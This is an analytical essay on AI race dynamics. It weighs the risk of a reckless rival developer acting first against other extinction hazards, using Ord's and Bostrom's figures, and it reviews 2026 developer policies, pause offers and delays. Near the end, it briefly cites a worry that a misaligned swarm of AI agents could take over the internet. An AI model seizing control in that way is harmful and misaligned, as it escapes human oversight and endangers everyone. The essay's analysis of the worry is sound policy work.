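A developer that waits for decades is exposed to war, disease and other hazards in the meantime. For anyone whose aim is humanity's survival, the danger of being overtaken is usually greater than all of those hazards combined, as people who argue about pauses often claim. The other things that could end humanity are very unlikely to do so in any given year, so even a modest annual risk from a rival is greater.

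### The other hazards

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how large the natural risk could be without listing every natural danger. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, which makes a high extinction rate unlikely. If the annual risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the 1 in 87,000 figure to 1 in 870,000.

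Only a species that has survived can do this calculation, which might bias the answer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of that bias. In the simplest, the bias raised the limits by less than a factor of two. It became severe only if a species always needs a long, nearly fixed time to develop science, which they find implausible.

The same method gives only loose limits on human-made dangers, because they are so new. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so the one-in-ten test rules out only rates above about 2.8% a year. Estimates of these risks therefore rest on judgement. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. His figures include both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The table below converts them into constant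 yearly chances, in the same way as Justin Lin's forecast earlier.

MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists the rest of Ord's estimates: 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and other environmental damage, 1 in 50 for a group of other human-made risks that includes nanotechnology, and 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks. If all the risks on Ord's list are independent, those other than AI come to about 9% a century, or 0.09% a year, which is close to the 0.1% background hazard in the worked cases above. The total excludes Ord's figure for AI because that figure covers the step risk itself.

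| Hazard | Yearly figure | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural extinction | Below 0.007%, probably below 0.0012% | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, from 200,000 years of survival |
| Nuclear war | 0.001% | Ord's 1 in 1,000 a century |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.034% | Ord's 1 in 30 a century |
| Everything on Ord's list except AI | 0.09% | The combined figure above |
| Rival term, low case | 0.5% | Rival rate of 5%, excess risk of 10 points |
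| Rival term, high case | 10% | Rival rate of 50%, excess risk of 20 points |

The two rival cases are illustrations rather than estimates, but even in the lower one, the risk is about 15 times that from engineered pandemics and more than five times that from everything else on Ord's list combined.

The risk from a rival can be the largest hazard of waiting without being a sufficient reason to stop waiting. In the main example, safety work removes 2.5 points of risk in the first year, five times what the rival adds in the low case. The developer should therefore wait in the low case, even though the rival is by far the biggest danger of doing so, but act at once in the high case.

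The yearly figures also don't show that background hazards keep accumulating, while a rival can take the first step only once, so the rival term can never add up to more than the excess risk. If the gap in safety stays fixed, the low case adds up to about 5 points over the fourteen years to 2040 and the high case to almost 20. Everything else on Ord's list adds a little over 1 in that time. The other hazards would take more than a century to match even the low case.

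### Comparing the wrong numbers

The rival rate is the yearly chance that another developer acts, so it has to be multiplied by the excess risk before it can be compared with extinction rates. If the rival rate is 50% a year and the excess risk is 20 points, the rival term is 10% a year, about 300 times the risk from engineered pandemics. With 1 point of excess risk, it is 0.5% a year, about 15 times the pandemic risk. A common mistake is to compare the 50% directly with the pandemic risk, which gives a ratio of almost 1,500.

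People rarely assume that every nuclear war would destroy humanity's prospects. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1% a year, Ord's estimate of the existential risk would imply that only about one such war in a thousand does so. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord explains that he did not rate the risk higher because scientists know of no way that an all-out war with existing arsenals would lead to extinction. Anyone who compares his figure with the raw chance that a rival developer acts first is therefore treating every such act as fatal, while treating almost every nuclear war as survivable.

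A subtler version of the mistake is to multiply the rival's rate of crossing by its whole step risk. If the rival crosses at a rate of 20% a year with a step risk of 30%, this gives 6% a year. But if the careful developer would otherwise have crossed with a step risk of 25%, the rival adds only 5 percentage points, so the right figure is 20% of that, or 1% a year. The 6% figure would be correct only if nobody would otherwise ever cross.

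### When the claim fails

The rival term equals the background hazard *b* when the rival rate is

*δ = b / (q − p)*

For a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the break-even rates are:

| Excess risk | Rival rate at which the two are equal |
| --- | --- |
| 1 point | 10% a year |
| 5 points | 2% a year |
| 10 points | 1% a year |
| 20 points | 0.5% a year |

Below these rates, being overtaken is no longer the main danger. An enforced worldwide agreement could bring rates that low, but only if it held better than earlier agreements, whose members defected at about 2% a year. With 10 points of excess risk, that defection rate gives a rival term of 0.2% a year, still twice the background hazard.

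The claim also fails while nobody is near the threshold. If no developer could cross it in the next five years, the rival rate would be zero for those years, and a pause would add only the background hazard. The pause might still add risk later, since a developer that lost ground during it would face a higher rival rate once crossing became possible.

This risk also doesn't outweigh the others when the leader is no safer than its rivals, because the excess risk is then zero or negative. But a very small safety advantage can still matter when companies are close together in the race. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received similar grades for existential safety, so their step risks might differ by only 1 percentage point. If a competitor would take the step in six months on average, that difference produces a rival term of 2% a year.

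People who think AI is fairly safe have less reason to accept that this risk outweighs the other hazards of waiting, because the excess risk can't be larger than the rival's own step risk. If the step risk is 1% and the rival rate is 10% a year, the rival term is at most 0.1% a year. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the danger of AI and also say that a reckless rival's AI is the greatest danger of waiting.

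### Counting only people now alive

This section has so far counted only the loss of humanity's future. When Bostrom counts only people now alive, ordinary death becomes the main hazard of waiting. He puts it at 2.5% a year, which is more than 25 times the combined annual risk from everything on Ord's list except AI. If the only alternative were never to have superintelligence, launching it would raise the life expectancy of people now alive as long as the risk of annihilation was below 97%.

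If the possibility of a rival acting first adds 2% a year to the risk of waiting, it is by far the largest hazard on the survival view. On Bostrom's view, it is slightly smaller than the hazard of ordinary death, and both are large. With 10 percentage points of excess risk from the rival, the annual chance that it acts first has to reach 25% to match the hazard of ordinary death, but only 1% to match the background hazard of extinction.

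The effect on the best wait is easiest to see in the main example, in which the rival's step risk stays at 30%.

| What counts | Best wait with no rival | Best wait with the rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's survival | 32 years | 2 years |
| Years of life for people now alive | 2.5 years | None |

Removing the rival would justify thirty more years of waiting for someone who cares about survival, but only two and a half on Bostrom's view. At the start, safety work adds 2.5 points a year, while the rival takes away 1 point and ordinary death about 1.8. The figure for death counts only the 75% chance that crossing would succeed, and allows for some people dying even afterwards. Neither loss alone is enough to end the wait, but together they exceed the gain from safety work.

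The two views differ because humanity continues after its current members die. If the aim is humanity's survival, deaths from old age are not a cost of waiting, so the risk of being overtaken by a rival only has to be compared with the risk of rare disasters. If only people now alive matter, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, but most of them would die within decades anyway. The claim that being overtaken outweighs the other hazards therefore holds mainly when the aim is humanity's survival. It is also weaker for a government that puts the chance of its own destruction at 1% a year, since that is twice the low case.

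Bostrom's 2.5% annual chance of death is probably too high for short waits. He says that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. He gets the higher figure by treating death as equally likely in every year of life, whereas most people die old. Using 0.8%, the best wait with the rival is a little over a year instead of none. The risk of dying during the wait also varies greatly from person to person. Under the same constant-rate assumption, someone with ten years left has a 10% chance of dying each year, which is as large as the rival term in the high case.

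Other choices about value also change the loss from ordinary death. In the main example, discounting future years of life at 3% a year lowers it from 1.8 points to about 1. If life after a successful crossing would also be twice as good, the loss rises to about 2.6. Bostrom had also planned to analyse the timing from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but left that for later. In reply to a comment, he said that, all things considered, he would not endorse the view that counts only existing people, though it might form part of a more plausible view.

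### How reliable the figures are

The natural rate is the best supported figure in the comparison because it rests on a long record. But *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports researcher Seth Baum's caution that the estimate ignores how natural threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. A volcanic winter might do more damage to people who depend on global supply chains than to the scattered bands of hunters who survived one.

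Estimates for engineered pandemics vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins contrast Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 with the view of Millett and Snyder-Beattie that such a pandemic has an "extremely low" chance of causing full extinction. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA suspects that even this range is too narrow. The estimates are also several years old. Ord has since said that nuclear risk has risen, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. For pandemics, he sees the risk lowered by much faster vaccine development and raised by AI models that could help people make pathogens.

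These doubts do little to weaken the claim. Even if all of Ord's non-AI estimates were three times too low, the total would still be less than 0.3% a year, which is below the low estimate of the risk from a rival. If his estimates were too high, the gap would be even larger.

The rival term is much less certain, partly because it multiplies two numbers that nobody has measured, the rival rate and the excess risk. The rival rate differs tenfold between the low and high cases, and the evidence on how far apart developers are does not show which case is closer to the truth. The excess risk is the rival's step risk minus the developer's, and both are guesses. If they are 30% and 25%, and each could be wrong by 5 points either way, the difference could be anywhere from −5 to 15 points, so even its sign is uncertain.

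Both guesses also depend on how dangerous advanced AI is in general. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. In a larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not base decisions on such forecasts. If it is right, governments also cannot rely on the claim that being overtaken is the largest hazard, because that claim depends on the same kind of forecast.

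The high case is hard to reconcile with Ord's estimate of AI risk. It requires a rival that will probably cross within two years and whose step risk is at least 20%. If the careful developer kept waiting, the world would face a risk of about 20% or more, at least twice the 1 in 10 risk that Ord assigns to AI from all developers over a century.

The rival term may also rank first partly because it is so uncertain. Suppose two hazards each have a true risk of 0.1% a year. One is well measured, but the estimate of the other is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. Half the time, the poorly measured hazard will appear to be 1% a year and rank first. Statisticians call this tendency the optimiser's curse. It is a reason to lower a high estimate of the rival term before acting on it, and by more than for a hazard with a long record.

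## How is the argument used, and does it hold up?

In February 2026, Anthropic, a leading developer, wrote the fear of being overtaken into its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had until then promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new policy replaced that promise with conditional ones.

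Anthropic's reason was that the total risk depends on many developers. If one paused while others carried on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

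The old promise was also less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

The new promises depend on where the competitors are:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
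| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risk contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

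None of these promises covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is what people who fear being overtaken usually describe. Such races may also be the norm, since the top public model has recently stayed on top for about a month on average. Anthropic does not define a "significant" lead, and expects it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

The rule for when to cross supports part of this policy. Under the rule, a leader should use the part of its lead that it is nearly sure of, and then act if the rival's version would be much more dangerous. But if Anthropic and a close competitor were equally unprepared, the excess risk would be zero. Anthropic would then have to keep waiting under the rule, but the policy doesn't commit it to any delay.

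The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have moved in the same direction. Competitors also cannot rely on the exact wording of these promises for long. Anthropic, for example, revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026.

### Offers to stop together

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and it could verify that they had. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic considers such a pause harder to verify than most arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

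Anthropic concedes in the same document that one company could pause alone immediately. It expects this to achieve much less, because another company would become the front-runner. Under the rule for when to cross, a new front-runner makes the crossing more dangerous only if it is less safe than the company that paused, and Anthropic doesn't estimate the difference in safety between them.

The next month, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no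 company or country can slow things down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, setting common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

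That belief depends on fast safety progress. A step risk of 25% falls to about 20% after two more years if it drops by 9.5% a year, but to about 6% if it halves every year.

Amodei does not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs restrictions on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft. Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that Amodei called the possibility that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal.

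### What the 2026 delays cost

Several delays in 2026 give some evidence of how much a leader loses by waiting. In the longest, Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, a decision Amodei defended in October (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter piece critical of the company, dates the delay from February to June and quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

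Rivals did lead in public during that time, with models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind holding the top score on Epoch AI's index from February until at least late April. But by late October, Anthropic's best model was narrowly ahead of OpenAI's on Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic remained among the leaders despite holding back a release for four months. The case is weak evidence about the effects of pausing development, though, because Anthropic could keep working on its models in the meantime.

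In two other cases, the US government caused the delay. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Chinese models were still six to seven months behind in late 2026, so these delays did not put China ahead.

Only one of these delays affected the development of a new model. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the new start date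 as January 2027 and reports that smaller research projects are continuing. The delay had not ended by early December, and Anthropic may extend it.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The measured leads support him, as they are small enough that a company could easily lose first place by waiting six weeks. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, and each new leader between December 2025 and April 2026 beat the previous one by 0.7 to 1.7 points.

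The benefit is harder to estimate. Six weeks would cut a step risk of 25% to 24.7% at the slow rate of safety progress used earlier, and to 23.1% at the fast rate. Anthropic may make faster safety progress than usual, because it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

It is too early to say whether a rival has gained from this delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but Google probably trained them before Anthropic's delay could have made any difference. Any loss to Anthropic will show only when its next model arrives later than it otherwise would have.

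Tech Trenches raises the more basic problem that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. Anthropic did tell investors in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. This is some evidence for the delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

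Anthropic's February policy committed the company to delaying in a close race only if its competitors had strong safety measures. By late October it had nevertheless chosen to delay, with rivals close behind. Even a company that has made the fear of being overtaken part of its policy evidently thinks it can delay for weeks, though nobody has tried a delay of years.

### Who is the careful one?

A developer that hurries to act before less careful rivals assumes that it is safer than they are. Several developers can each believe they are the safest, but at most one can be right.

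Suppose three developers have step risks of 20%, 25% and 30%. The first developer's rivals are on average 7.5 percentage points riskier than it is, and the third's are 7.5 points safer. The average difference across all three developers is zero, because if one developer is riskier than another, the other is safer by the same amount. If all three think they are the 20% developer, the one at 30% will rush to stop two others that are safer than it is.

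In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, one of the few people who have seen more than one of these companies from the inside. Coxon did pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September. He thinks neither company is acting responsibly. This is one person's judgement, but it fits the D+ that the Future of Life Institute gave both companies for existential safety.

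The best reply is that although symmetry shows that most of these beliefs are wrong, any particular developer may still be right. Anthropic's overall grade of C+, for example, is well above the F that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received. A developer can reasonably claim to be safer than a named rival if outsiders have compared the two. Its claim to be safer than "others" in general is much weaker, especially when its closest competitor has nearly the same grade.

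In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that Anthropic's strategy is to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He describes a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are possible and others copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices won them over. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in those practices.

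If this works, it lowers the rivals' step risk, which is good for everyone but also reduces the excess risk and so weakens the case for getting there first. Amodei acknowledges another difficulty, that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He also cites Amodei's concession that a company can still set an example from second place. If so, a developer can have this effect without leading, though the effect may be smaller.

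### A fear that can confirm itself

When every developer hurries because the others might go first, they give each other a reason to hurry. In the extreme case, this mutual pressure is the only source of the danger.

Suppose two equally careful developers each have a step risk of 25% that falls by 9.5% a year, and each wrongly believes that the other's will stay at 30%. Both would like to wait, but only until just before the other acts. If one plans to cross in two years, the other plans to cross the day before, so the first moves its own date earlier. This continues until both are ready to cross today, with a 75% chance of a good outcome. If each had known that the other was just as safe, both could have waited 32 years for a 96% chance.

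David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, made a similar accusation after Anthropic's June statement. According to Outlook Business, he complained that the company warns that self-improving AI could end humanity, races ahead anyway, and then asks the government to save people from it.

A company can answer that it can consistently want a rule for everyone that it would not follow alone, just as a country may favour a disarmament treaty without disarming first. The offer to stop if others verifiably stop is also a way out of the loop, because the company no longer has a reason to hurry once enough rivals accept.

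Such an offer is weak because, as long as nobody can verify who has slowed down, every developer can make it and keep racing without breaking its word. Tech Trenches called the June offer a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. A developer can show that it means the offer by helping to create the conditions that would trigger it. For example, it can let evaluators work inside the company, which gives rivals a better chance of learning whether it has slowed down. Amodei says Anthropic has begun to do this.

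Some critics object to who is making the offer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that society should not leave the pace of AI to the industry, least of all to the company winning the race. Anthropic has a lot to lose from a real slowdown. It raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

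A commercial motive is a reason to ask for evidence from outside the company, though it does not make the argument false. Amodei agrees with part of Karpf's criticism, since he wants Congress to set the limits. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require every leading company to wait at least 60 to 90 days, and that a government agency be able to extend the wait. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder whom Freedom Bunker cites, objects that large companies would write such rules to suit themselves and that nobody would oversee the regulator.

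### If somebody else would do it anyway

The claim that somebody else will build the technology is partly a forecast, and it often sounds more certain than it is. Suppose a rival has a fixed step risk of 30% and a 5% chance of crossing each year. It has about a 50% chance of crossing by 2040, so the total risk it creates by then is about 15%. A developer that crosses today at 25% to prevent this would increase the danger. If the rival's yearly chance of crossing were 20%, it would create a risk of about 28% by 2040, and going first would reduce the danger slightly.

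With step risks of *p* for the developer and *q* for the rival, crossing today is safer than staying out altogether only if the chance that the rival goes ahead is greater than

*p / q*

which is 83% in this example. Even above that level, waiting a while and then crossing may be better than either.

Even if the rival is almost certain to go ahead, most people would not accept that as a complete excuse. A dealer who sells a gun to a man who has said he plans to murder someone is responsible for the sale, even if the shop next door would have sold him one. Similarly, a developer that causes a catastrophe has harmed people who never agreed to the risk, whatever its rival planned to do.

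The strongest answer is that those people would not have agreed to the rival's greater risk either. A developer that could have protected them, but stood aside to avoid blame, would be putting its own innocence ahead of their lives. This answer is persuasive when a rival is nearly certain to act and clearly more dangerous. When the two versions are about equally dangerous, acting first makes the developer responsible without protecting anyone. Concern about responsibility should therefore favour waiting in close cases.

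Amodei appears to accept some limit of this kind. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Someone who cared only about keeping a worse rival from going first would have no reason to stop, because the rival would still be there.

### What the winner would gain

Governments mostly apply the argument to security rather than accidents. Chen reports that in September President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". His claim is about who will hold power, and the evidence on safety practices has little bearing on it.

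Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that nobody has explained what winning would consist of, including which capabilities the lead must cover, how large it must be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter in a conflict. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of them, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. The Chinese state-backed newspaper Global Times has responded to Amodei's plan by calling it a "silent AI Cold War" and arguing that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control.

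The size of the lead makes these questions harder to answer. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker. A country that crossed first would have about that long to turn its success into lasting protection. If it failed, the rival could still cross, and the world would have run both risks.

Bauschard nevertheless agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, because democracies need enough capability to deter an attack. Amodei adds that going first could help, because he expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This is a better argument than the bare claim that whoever goes first wins, but it needs support from tests of how well such defences work.

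Neither point shows that the United States must go as fast as it can. Deterrence doesn't require the largest possible lead, only enough capability. ChinaTalk concludes that the country could slow down and probably stay ahead, because Chinese companies rely on following American ones.

### What a developer would have to state

These disputes are hard to settle because people who use the argument rarely give numbers. Anthropic's policy refers to a "significant" lead, a competitor that will "soon" catch up and a "strong" argument for safety. Amodei has given rough figures for the lead and the length of the delay, but the policy and his essays contain no estimate of how much more dangerous a rival's system would be.

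Developers have good reasons to be reluctant to publish figures. Estimates of the risk from AI are very unreliable, and a precise figure can make a guess look like a measurement. Publishing the exact size of a lead might also make a close race more intense. But a developer can give a range and show sensitive figures to evaluators in confidence. If it cannot even say whether a rival's system would be more dangerous than its own, it has no basis for claiming that it must go first.

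Four statements would make the claim testable.

| What the developer states | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Its lead over a named rival, with a cautious estimate as well as a best guess | The rival catches up much earlier or much later |
| The chance that the rival crosses during the planned wait | The developer repeatedly gives high chances and nothing happens |
| How much more dangerous the rival's version would be | Evaluators with access to both companies find no difference |
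| What safety work it would do with the time, and how far that would cut the risk | The time passes without the work, or tests show no improvement |

The second statement is the hardest to test, because nobody has crossed yet. Developers could start by predicting nearer events, such as the date by which a rival will release a model with a particular dangerous skill. Chief executives can make dated claims, as Amodei did in September when he worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

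Anthropic's account of its current delay comes closest to the fourth statement. Anthropic says which staff it has moved and what security work they are doing. UA.News reports that the company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. However, Anthropic has not said how much it expects the delay to reduce the risk.

With these figures, anyone could do a simple check. Let *R* be the chance that the rival crosses during the wait and *g* the amount by which safety work would lower the developer's own step risk. Crossing now is better than waiting until the end of that period only if the rival's step risk exceeds the developer's present one by more than

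*g(1 − R) / R*

Suppose a developer with a step risk of 25% is considering a six-month wait, and its rival has a 30% chance of crossing in that time. If safety progress is slow, six months of work removes 1.2 percentage points of risk. The developer should go first only if its rival's step risk is at least 3 points higher than its own, which is plausible for many pairs of companies. If the risk halves every year, the same wait removes about 7 points, and the developer would have to show that its rival's risk is at least 17 points higher.
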